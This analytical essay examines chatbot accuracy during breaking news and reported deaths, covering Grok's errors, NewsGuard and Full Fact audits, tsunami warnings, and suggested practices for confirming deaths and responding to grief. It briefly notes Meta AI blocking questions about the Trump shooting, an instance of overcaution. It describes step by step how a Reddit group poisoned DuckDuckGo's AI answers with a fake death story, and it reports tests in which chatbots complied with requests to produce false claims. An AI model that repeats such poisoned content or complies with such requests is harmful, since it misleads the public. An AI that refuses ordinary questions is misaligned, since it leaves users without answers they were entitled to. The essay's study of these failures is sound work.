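Corrections did not always work. After Israeli strikes on Tehran, a genuine video showed flames running along drainage canals beside a road. Grok misidentified it as footage of a 2017 wildfire in California. Users sent Grok footage of the real wildfire for comparison, and X's head of product told it to revise its answer to match a correction users had attached, but Grok still gave the same answer.

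Telling a chatbot to be more sceptical would make it deny real events more often, even if it accepted fewer fakes. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, told Factnameh that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question. Factnameh gives the example of an AI-generated video of falling missiles, which Grok called real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel when asked in English but linked to Gaza when asked in Arabic.

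DFRLab measured how a correction affected Grok's answers during the June 2025 war. It studied 312 replies about one AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. At first, 31% of the replies accepted that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and Grok sometimes gave contradictory answers within the same minute. X then displayed a community note, a correction that users write and rate, under the video. The earliest screenshot of the note dates from 2:39 p.m. Eastern time, and Grok began citing it at 2:40. Grok cited the note 67 times when calling the video inauthentic, although a few replies still treated the video as real.

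The timing and the citations make it very likely that the note improved the answers, although this was not a controlled experiment. The chatbot needed a short, specific correction about that video, which general news about the war could not provide.

Grok appears in most of these cases partly because researchers can collect its public replies on X. Errors in private ChatGPT conversations usually go unseen. Other products make similar mistakes. Full Fact's *Fact check* found that AI summaries in Google Lens, an image search tool, gave misleading information about videos supposedly showing the Air India crash of June 2025.

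### Better answers under pressure

Chatbots can handle an unconfirmed claim well. In June 2025, a post seen more than four million times claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. Its author had made the same claim earlier as an April Fool's joke. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. Grok could have added that the story began as a joke, but it did not call the claim true or false without evidence.

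The US capture of Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026 shows that chatbots may be able to answer correctly soon after news breaks. At 8:35 a.m. Eastern time, an Associated Press report by Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) stated that the United States had struck Venezuela and said it had captured Maduro. WIRED tested the chatbots less than half an hour later. Claude and Gemini got the news right, so ChatGPT and Perplexity, which denied it, had failed to find or use existing reporting.

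A good early answer could have attributed the claim, with a sentence such as "The United States says it has captured Maduro." That was safe to say even before other governments had confirmed the capture. When Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later, OpenAI had apparently fixed the problem. On 5 January, a reporter for Republic World (2026) put the same questions to four chatbots, and most answered accurately.

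### What Full Fact and NewsGuard measured

Full Fact and NewsGuard both test chatbots on claims they know or suspect to be false, but at different stages. The first round of Full Fact's before-and-after trial, published in August 2026, is close to what a user faces when a rumour is new.

In the second round, some models cited the charity's fact checks when they corrected themselves. This suggests that a published correction helps, although other outlets may have covered the same claims between the two rounds. The charity's count of 39 major errors is not a failure rate.

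In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims about topics in the news, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Its latest audit, from May 2026, tested the same 11 chatbots, again on ten false claims. The public page for that audit gives no overall rate, so January's figure is the most recent one available there.

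A much-quoted earlier audit, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), reports that ten chatbots gave false information 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to zero. If all responses that were neither false nor refusals were correct debunkings, the chatbots debunked 51% of the claims in 2024 and 65% in 2025. The Decoder also notes that debunking improved.

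The share of false answers across all prompts nearly doubled, but among the prompts that the chatbots answered, it rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. If the chatbots had started answering the prompts they used to refuse, with the same error rate as before, that alone would account for roughly half of the overall increase.

Testing chatbots only on false claims makes them seem less accurate than they are in ordinary use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot is wrong on 28% of questions about false rumours and 5% of all other questions. If one question in 50 concerns a rumour, its overall error rate is about 5.5%. NewsGuard also makes its test harder on purpose. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes three kinds of prompt used in the test: neutral questions, questions that assume the claim is true, and malicious requests to spread it.

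Chatbots debunked about three quarters of the false stories in the test that NewsGuard ran with NPR, but they may do worse on a rumour that is one hour old. The stories had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the researchers asked about them in mid-July, when some were months old. NewsGuard also already knew that they were false, so corrections were more likely to exist.

Small samples add uncertainty. With ten claims, each accounts for a tenth of the responses, so replacing one easy claim with a very hard one could raise the overall rate by up to ten percentage points. Chatbots can also pick up rumours from reputable newspapers. In an audit in *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), six of 11 chatbots repeated a rumour about a Chinese cargo plane six days after it began, by which time well-known newspapers had carried it.

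NPR counted a response as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI presented the false story first and mentioned the lack of official confirmation in its sixth paragraph. Google objected that many "failed" responses contained useful context. That objection is fair for people who read the whole response, but someone following an emergency may stop before reaching the context.

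Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports better results for ordinary questions. Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of those questions, on British civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. None of the models repeated the core misinformation on the sensitive questions, though some presented outdated rules as current. The topics were mostly long-running, so the result is weak evidence of how models perform in the first hours of a crisis.

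### Questions on which safety depends

On 29 July 2025, authorities issued a tsunami warning for Hawaii at 2:43 p.m. after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast. Grok told an X user that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m. and that "Hawaii is safe". According to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), Grok correctly told another user four minutes later that evacuations were continuing. The centre did not downgrade the warning until after 10:30 p.m.

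The correct information was available, as it was at Bondi. The tsunami caused no major damage, but anyone who went back to the beach on Grok's advice would have been there before the waves arrived.

Telling people too early that a tsunami warning has ended can do far more harm than telling them too late. Suppose, for illustration, that returning to the coast during a tsunami is 1,000 times as harmful as spending needless hours on high ground. Under the decision rule for declining, the chatbot would then have to be more than 99.9% sure that the warning had ended before announcing the all-clear. In practice, only a current notice from the warning centre can justify that confidence. The chatbot needs much less certainty to repeat an active warning.

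The safest instruction depends on the danger. People should move uphill in a tsunami, but they may need to stay indoors during a chemical leak. A designer therefore cannot program one cautious reply for every disaster, and the chatbot has to give the instructions for the particular event and place.

Questions about infection are harder because the answer depends on the person. During an outbreak, a parent may ask whether a feverish child can wait until morning. False reassurance could delay treatment, while sending every feverish child to hospital could expose healthy families to the infection and fill beds that others need. Refusing to answer also wastes time. The chatbot should first ask about danger signs, such as difficulty breathing, and tell the parent to call emergency services if the child has any. It can then give the health authority's current advice.

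### Alerts, emergency links and limits on inference

A company can reduce the risk by showing official alerts outside the chatbot's generated text, where the model can't change "warning" to "cancelled". After users complained about its AI summaries during the tsunami, Google told SFGATE, in a report carried by The Star, that its search now showed a dedicated alert feature. Beaty recommends putting official alerts at the top of relevant searches and announcing the all-clear as deliberately as the warning. Both proposals are sensible, but Beaty presents no trial of them in a chatbot.

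Research on curated sources provides indirect support. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that high-quality, selected evidence helped much more than extra reasoning or web search. No finished fact checks exist for a new disaster, but an official warning is one of the few selected sources that can be available within minutes.

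A smaller test by NewsGuard also suggests that access to good sources helps chatbots avoid producing false claims. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) asked three voice chatbots to produce false claims in the style of a radio report. ChatGPT Voice complied 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time. NewsGuard attributes Alexa+'s result to its access to accurate news, but the products differ in other ways, including their rules on harmful requests.

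An official alert can tell people to leave without telling them which roads are clear. Hawaii's warnings went out quickly in July 2025, but SAN's *Officials, experts grapple with how to improve tsunami warning issues in July* describes Hilo residents who met evacuation bottlenecks and feared being trapped in a future disaster. Rumours can fill the gap in road information. *Fact check* (Baig, Weber and colleagues, 2025) examines false claims from the tsunami, including one about a road linked to Oprah Winfrey. If the chatbot has no current road data, it should say so before suggesting a route.

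Links to emergency services are easy to add and do not require the model to judge the event. The evidence that they help is weak, because none of these tests measured whether users followed the links or reached safety sooner. Most ChatGPT users say they do not click through to sources, so the reply should include the emergency number and the most urgent instruction in full. Users need the instruction as well as the number because emergency lines may be overloaded in a disaster.

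A temporary limit on inference lets the chatbot report confirmed facts but stops it from drawing some conclusions. For a few hours, it might name a suspect, authenticate a video or declare an area safe only if a listed authority had already done so. This is much narrower than Meta AI's block on questions about the Trump shooting. If a user asked whether a video shows Tel Aviv, the chatbot could describe the visible signs and buildings and say what someone would still need to confirm. Mahadevan recommends narrow requests like this over asking Grok "Is this real?"

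The Qaani replies show that a chatbot can consistently withhold a conclusion, but they do not show that a general limit would work. A company could test such a limit by replaying the first hours of past events, giving the chatbot only the pages that existed at the time, and counting the rumours the limit blocked and the true reports it delayed.

The chatbot should lift the limit separately for each claim. At Bondi, it could have named al-Ahmed from about 11 p.m., once 7News had identified him, while still withholding other names. In Hawaii, it should have kept repeating the tsunami warning until the centre downgraded it that night.

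## Reporting and discussing the death of a public figure

The death of a public figure tests every approach, even though whether someone has died seems the easiest claim to separate from the rest of a story. A chatbot that declines to say whether an actor has died may seem to be hinting that she has. Live search can return a hoax, and death hoaxes are common because anyone can write one in a sentence. Opening with sympathy assumes that the user is sad, but the user may just be curious or may have loathed the person. Users also soon ask for an opinion, since people start arguing about a politician's or a singer's record within hours.

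Mistakes also hurt people who have never used the chatbot. A false report of a man's death may reach his mother before he can call to say he is well. After a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, an American conservative activist, in September 2025, a false story circulated that Kirk's widow had announced a pregnancy. Dirga (2025), in *False claims about Charlie Kirk and family fly after campus killing*, attributes such stories to social media pages that were apparently seeking clicks.

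Chatbots have declared living people dead, described dead people as living, and got the circumstances of real deaths wrong. These errors have different causes and need different remedies.

### Declaring a living person dead

In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The claim appeared in Search Assist, a feature that scans the web and writes a short answer. DuckDuckGo's help page explains that these answers always link to one or two sources. The false story reached the answer in five steps:

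1. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit community that posts nonsense in the hope that AI systems will absorb it, adopted a running joke that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. They wrote mock tributes and complained about AI models that insisted he was alive.
2. The joke grew to include Trump. Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, quotes a post that dated his death to 7 June and blamed a bite from Vance, which the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had supposedly recommended.
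3. A website called WKNA49, which looked like a local broadcaster's, ran the story as news.
4. Search Assist retrieved that article, along with an ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies. The ABC report did not mention Trump.
5. The model wrote an answer with a date and circumstances of death, and linked to both pages.

The two links seemed to corroborate the claim, but only one page made it, and the other just added a familiar name. According to *Incident 1644* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature. The company corrected the result and planned further updates.

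The wording of the question probably contributed to the false answer. A screenshot shows the query "when did trump die of rabies", which presupposes that he died. A search engine favours pages that match the words of a query, and only hoaxers had written pages that matched these. But Gray reports that users also got the false answer when they asked whether the president was dead, so leading questions cannot fully explain the error.

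Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, partly excuses the company because it relies on models from Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but that excuse is weak if DuckDuckGo's own software chose the pages. Reddit told Gray that it uses AI to detect coordinated fake behaviour and had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments, but a filter designed for bots may miss a joke told by thousands of real people.

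Simple checks would have caught this hoax. The Reddit post gave Vance a birth date in 2001 and an age of 205. More importantly, when reporters noticed the answer on about 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death, no major news organisation had reported that death. For a sitting president, that lack of coverage is almost conclusive evidence of a hoax. It would be much weaker evidence if the subject were a retired character actor and the first post were 20 minutes old. Software that judges a reported death should therefore consider how famous the person is and how long reporters have had to confirm it.

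Most death hoaxes are more plausible. PBS, the American public broadcaster, traced one from August 2025, when Trump had no public events for six days after a long televised Cabinet meeting. A journalist's post about Trump's empty weekend schedule drew 33.9 million views. Another post, with 13.8 million views, claimed without evidence that Trump had died that Wednesday. Google searches for "is Trump dead" peaked at 3 a.m. Eastern time on 30 August.

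A death hoax may continue even after its subject denies it. eNCA's *Trump health misinformation swirls despite denial* reports that the rumours continued after Trump dismissed them at a press conference. NewsGuard counted about 104,000 mentions of the hashtag "Trump dead" on X over several days.

A chatbot can best answer a false rumour that a public figure has died by giving dated evidence that the person is alive. For example, a doubtful user can check the statement "Photographers saw him leave the White House for his golf club on 30 August". "There is no evidence that he has died" is also true, but people who believe in a cover-up expect the evidence to be missing.

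### Describing a dead person as living

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May. Between 28 and 30 May, journalists in the EBU and BBC study asked chatbots "Who is the Pope?" The EBU reproduces answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini that all named Francis.

Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death. It cited the Dutch Wikipedia article about him, so the model may have started from the outdated name and looked up Francis instead of the current pope. A search for "current pope" would have been more likely to find Leo. The software could also have checked whether the person it named as pope had a date of death.

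ChatGPT's link was no help, because it led to the Wikipedia page about the broadcaster Yle. Gemini advised the user to look for articles about Francis on a Dutch broadcaster's website. The mistake still occurred in three products more than five weeks after one of the most widely reported deaths of the year. The EBU does not give an error rate for this question, so these answers do not show how common the mistake was.

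A chatbot may describe a dead person as living even when the user hasn't asked about a death. In the BBC's earlier test, in December 2024, ChatGPT described Ismail Haniyeh as part of the leadership of Hamas, although he had been assassinated in Iran that July. Questions about an organisation's leaders or an actor's next film don't obviously call for a check on who is still alive.

The answers about Charlie Kirk are harder to attribute to old training text, because some contradicted confirmation that was already online. A gunman shot Kirk at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025, and officials confirmed his death that day. Grok at first treated footage of the shooting as a joke. Futurism, a technology news site, quotes its replies that Kirk was "fine" and "handles roasts like a pro". Grok later reported that official statements had confirmed his death, but by the next morning its replies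 stated that he was "alive and active as of today" and that no credible reports contradicted this.

Perplexity made a similar reversal on 11 September, when its automated account on X wrote that a user's post contained misinformation because "Charlie Kirk is still alive", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The user had asked how gun reform could have saved Kirk's life, correctly assuming that he was dead. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025) also credits NewsGuard with finding the reply. Perplexity responded that it never claims to be completely accurate.

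Once a chatbot has found official confirmation of a death, it should go back to saying the person is alive only if the source retracts the statement or strong new evidence contradicts it. A sceptical post in a later search is not enough. A company could keep a checked register of notable deaths since the training cutoff and have the chatbot consult it before each answer. This would be easier to maintain than most lists of recent events because a correct date of death never becomes outdated, unlike a script about a suspended basketball season, which expires when play resumes. The company would still need a way to remove mistakes quickly.

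### Getting the circumstances wrong

Chatbots also gave false accounts of how Kirk died and what followed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1205* records that they described authentic video as satire and wrongly identified a Utah man as the suspect. The Blaze, a conservative American news site, reports that Grok called the FBI's reward offer a hoax. Citing CBS News, it also reports that Grok said there were conflicting reports about Kirk's condition after the official announcement of his death. Naming the wrong man was the most dangerous of these errors because strangers could look for him.

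Smaller errors can hurt relatives. In the BBC's December 2024 test, Perplexity gave 30 October as the date the broadcaster Michael Mosley went missing and November as the month searchers found his body, but he had died in June. His wife had said the family was "taking comfort" from how close he had come to safety. Perplexity's answer referred instead to the family's "relief", which could suggest a feeling his widow never expressed.

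Perplexity also altered the tribute from the family of the singer Liam Payne. They had called him a "kind, funny and brave soul", and the chatbot replaced "funny" with "loving" inside the quotation marks. The new word is just as kind, but it removes a detail his family had chosen. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reports that Copilot got the year of Payne's death wrong. In the BBC's test, eight of the 62 answers that quoted its articles contained a quotation that was altered or missing from the cited page. A chatbot should copy a family's statement exactly or paraphrase it without quotation marks.

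People can continue to dispute the circumstances of a death after the death itself is certain. PolitiFact found no evidence for a podcaster's claim that people in Kirk's own organisation had betrayed him. The surveillance footage, ballistics, written confessions and matching DNA it cited did not indicate an internal operation. A chatbot that presented the betrayal theory and the investigators' findings as equally credible would mislead the user and repeat an accusation against living colleagues. It can instead explain the published evidence and leave any verdict on the defendant to the court.

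### How newsrooms confirm a death

News organisations have different rules, but a careful newsroom generally takes the same steps before announcing a death:

- Reporters look for a source in a position to know, such as a close relative, the person's agent, a hospital, the police or a coroner.
- They check that the source is genuine, for instance by ringing a number they already had, because hoaxers impersonate agents and take over social media accounts.
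- They find out where other reports came from, in case all of them copied one post.
- They name the source in the story and leave out the cause until the family or an official has established it.

News organisations sometimes report deaths that have not happened. In January 2011, NPR wrongly reported that Gabrielle Giffords, an American congresswoman, had died after a gunman shot her in Arizona, and other major outlets carried the report too. A chatbot that judged the report by how many outlets carried it would have become more confident as the error spread.

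An official source can also be wrong. In October 2017, CBS News reported that the musician Tom Petty had died, citing the Los Angeles police. The police then said they could not confirm the death, and Petty died later that night. Because CBS had named its source, readers could tell whose confirmation had failed.

An accurate report of a death can still come too soon. After Kobe Bryant, the retired basketball player, died in a helicopter crash in January 2020, the Los Angeles County sheriff criticised the celebrity news site TMZ for publishing the news before officials had told the families. A chatbot usually cannot know whether officials have reached the relatives, so it should leave out the names of private individuals who died alongside a celebrity until the authorities or the families release them.

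The report on Kirk in the AI Incident Database lists the work that is lost when people rely on a chatbot for verification: phoning local officials, checking first-hand documents and authenticating images. A chatbot that answers in a few seconds normally does none of this, so it can only judge whether someone else has. It should state a death as fact when a reliable outlet names a source who would know and has confirmed it. Otherwise, it should report who is making the claim and what confirmation is missing.

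The decision rule for declining can be adapted to a question with three possible answers: "yes", "no" and "unconfirmed". Let p be the probability that the person has died. Suppose that a correct yes or no is worth 1 and "unconfirmed" is worth 0. A false report of death costs d, and a false denial costs a. Then "yes" is better than "unconfirmed" when

p > d / (1 + d),

and "no" is better than "unconfirmed" when

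p < 1 / (1 + a).

If d = 19 and a = 4, the chatbot should answer "yes" when it puts the probability that the person has died above 95%, and "no" when it puts it below 20%. In between, it should explain that nobody has confirmed the death. The numbers are invented, but it makes sense to penalize a false report more heavily, because it can terrify relatives and spread far beyond the conversation. A false denial usually harms fewer people, although it can be cruel to someone in mourning.

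The calculation also shows why "unconfirmed" is not always the safe answer. It suits a rumour with a 30% chance of being true, which falls in the middle range. But once officials had announced Kirk's death, p was close to 1, and Grok was wrong to describe the reports as conflicting.

### When the death is a suicide

Suicides tend to rise after prominent coverage of a celebrity's suicide, and detailed accounts of the method appear to lead to more deaths by the same method. In its guidance for the media, the World Health Organization (WHO) therefore asks journalists not to describe the method or location, publish the contents of a suicide note, sensationalise the death or present suicide as a solution to problems. The WHO also warns against reducing the cause to one event, such as a divorce or a bad review. It advises journalists to tell readers where to find help and to take particular care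 when reporting on celebrities' suicides.

A chatbot user, unlike a newspaper reader, can keep asking follow-up questions until the answers add up to a full description of the suicide method, even if each answer reveals only a little. Links can also expose users to this information, because the page that best supports the date of death may describe the method in its headline. The chatbot should then link to a more careful source, even if the search engine ranks it lower.

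A chatbot should not infer suicide from the wording of early reports. "Police do not suspect foul play" is also consistent with a heart attack, an accident or an overdose. If the family has said only that the person died suddenly at home, the cause is unknown, even if strangers online confidently discuss the person's mental health.

If a singer's family has confirmed his suicide and a user asks, "How did he do it?", a suitable reply would be: "His family has said he died by suicide. I'm not going to describe how, because those details can put other people at risk. I can tell you what they've said about his life. If this has brought up thoughts of suicide for you, you can call or text 988 in the United States at any time." The reply answers the part of the question that is safe to answer and offers help without assuming the user needs it. If the user then discloses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot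 should shift the conversation from the singer to the user.

General tests of news accuracy do not cover the WHO guidance on reporting suicide. An answer could earn full marks under the EBU's criteria, for example, while describing a suicide method in detail. A test based on the WHO guidance could ask about past celebrity suicides through a neutral question, repeated requests for detail, and a message from someone in distress. Graders would have to check each conversation as a whole, including the linked pages, because a user can assemble the details over several turns. They would check whether it gave the method or location, whether it attributed the death to a single cause, and whether it offered help.

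### Kobe Bryant and grief for a stranger

Kobe Bryant died on 26 January 2020 with his 13-year-old daughter Gianna and seven other people. The public was already talking to the Alexa Prize socialbots, and the quarterfinals began eight days later. Emora, Emory University's bot, had material on his death, which its designers mention in their account of the competition.

*Emora* mentions Bryant's death in a single clause, which lists his "untimely passing" among the current events that the sports component could discuss. It does not give the bot's words, explain whether the bot raised the death itself, or describe what happened when a user was upset. The only related rating is an average for all conversations that included sports, so it does not show how users reacted to discussion of his death.

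The component that covered Bryant's death also discussed recent games and invited opinions on players' performances. This suits a fan who wants to remember Bryant's best game, but some users may have wanted to talk about loss. The same approach could go badly wrong with a parent who was thinking about Bryant's daughter.

People can grieve for someone they have never met. Psychologists call a fan's one-sided attachment to a performer a parasocial relationship. The death may also revive grief for someone the user knew, such as a father who loved the same songs. Friends who would offer sympathy after a relative's death may find grief for a public figure silly, which gives the fan a reason to confide in a chatbot.

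Research on mourning for celebrities is often based on people who post tributes or describe themselves as fans. It is good evidence that the grief can be real, but not of how many people who ask a chatbot about a death are grieving, since some may only want to check a fact.

The chatbot should therefore take its tone from the user's message, not from the death itself. Suppose Odile Marsh, an invented singer, died this morning and her family has confirmed it. The table gives suitable openings for replies to different messages.

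| The user's message | A suitable opening |
|---|---|
| "Is it true about Odile Marsh?" | "Yes. Her family announced this afternoon that she died this morning." |
| "I grew up on her songs. I can't stop crying." | "I'm sorry. It sounds as if her music has been with you for most of your life." |
| "Good riddance." | "Her death has brought out strong feelings. Is there something she did that you want to talk about?" |
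| "What year was Odile Marsh born? It's for a quiz." | The year, with no condolences |

"I'm heartbroken too" would suit none of these users. In experiments on machine sympathy, people discounted it most when the machine claimed to share their feelings, and here the claim would also be false. In its answer to the hostile user, the chatbot neither joins in nor lectures. A user who had worked for Marsh might have a serious reason for the remark, and a rebuke would end the conversation before the chatbot learned what it was.

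### Respect for the dead and a disputed record

Bryant's death also started an argument about what people should mention and when. In 2003, a hotel employee in Colorado accused him of rape, and prosecutors charged him with sexual assault. They dropped the case the following year after she decided not to testify. Bryant apologised to her, saying he had believed the encounter was consensual but understood that she did not see it that way. He later settled her civil suit. On the day he died, a Washington Post reporter posted a link to an old article about the case. The newspaper suspended her, then reinstated her after colleagues protested.

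People who wanted to wait could point to the families of the nine dead, who had learned of their loss only hours earlier. The history would have been just as accurate a day later. The opposing argument is that if everyone waits, tributes alone shape the public memory, and people who have accused a famous man see the press treat mentioning their accusations as bad manners.

A chatbot can avoid much of this conflict because it answers one person's question, whereas a newspaper chooses what to show all its readers. If a user asks when Bryant died or who was on the helicopter, the chatbot has no reason to mention the 2003 case. If the user asks for an account of his life, leaving the case out would be misleading. The answer should state the accusation, the dropped charge, the apology and the settlement precisely, because "he was a rapist" goes beyond what any court found and "he was cleared"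 is false.

Chatbots need to be more precise about a person who has died. In the United States and England, relatives generally cannot sue for defamation of a dead person, so a company faces less legal pressure to get the facts right. Live search can also give a distorted picture of the person, since most pages published in the first day or two are tributes from friends and colleagues. After a politically divisive death, the results may instead be full of attacks. The chatbot should also look for reporting on the person's conduct from before the death, when journalists weren't writing an obituary.

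### One death and three questions

Odile Marsh, the invented singer, was 68 and had founded a group of shelters for homeless teenagers. At 2 p.m., an anonymous account posts that she has died of an overdose. At 2:20, a user who has already mentioned Marsh by name asks, "Is she dead?"

The search returns a website registered that morning and hundreds of posts that repeat the first one. No news organisation has reported the death. The right answer is: "I can't confirm that. As of 2:20 p.m., people on social media are saying that Odile Marsh has died, but I've found no statement from her family or agent and no news report. The claim seems to come from one anonymous account. She gave a live radio interview yesterday evening."

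This reply acknowledges the rumour, so the user does not think the chatbot has missed it. It leaves out the alleged overdose because repeating it would attach a damaging detail to an unconfirmed claim. The radio interview is useful context, but Marsh could have died after it, so the reply does not conclude that Marsh is alive.

At 5 p.m., her agent releases a statement from the family, and a news agency reports it after speaking to the agent. When the user asks again, the chatbot should answer: "Yes. Odile Marsh died this morning at the age of 68, according to a statement from her family at 5 p.m. They have not given a cause. When you asked earlier, I couldn't find any confirmation."

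The reply answers the question in its first word and explains in its last sentence why the answer has changed. The rumour was right about the death, but that does not make it reliable about the overdose. If the user asks about the overdose, the chatbot should say that neither the family nor any official has given a cause of death. If the user writes "I can't believe it", sympathy is clearly appropriate in the next reply.

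The next day the user asks, "Was she a good person?" Tributes have multiplied overnight, but older reports describe a dispute at the shelters. The model can follow the company's rules about describing views on moral questions and still give a specific answer: "She did a great deal of good, and some people say she treated them badly. Her shelters housed about 4,000 teenagers, and many of them credit her with turning their lives around. In 2019, five former employees accused her of bullying. An independent inquiry upheld two of the complaints and found too little evidence to decide the other three. She apologised for one of the upheld complaints and disputed the other. Her admirers tend to emphasise the shelters, and her critics point out that the staff who complained were keeping them open."

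The chatbot should not reply "She was a wonderful person", which would ignore the employees, or "I can't judge people", which would withhold facts that help the user to judge. It should also say that the inquiry upheld two of the complaints and could not decide the other three, because describing all five as proven or as unproven would be false.

The user's answer to "What made you ask?" may change what the chatbot should say next. If the user says, "I lived in one of her shelters and I feel guilty for being so sad," the chatbot could reply, "You can be grateful for what she did for you and still take the complaints seriously. What was the shelter like?" It does not need to repeat the inquiry's findings. If the user was one of the five employees, the chatbot could start by saying that public praise for someone who hurt you can be hard to hear and asking what happened, rather than by describing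 the shelters' achievements.
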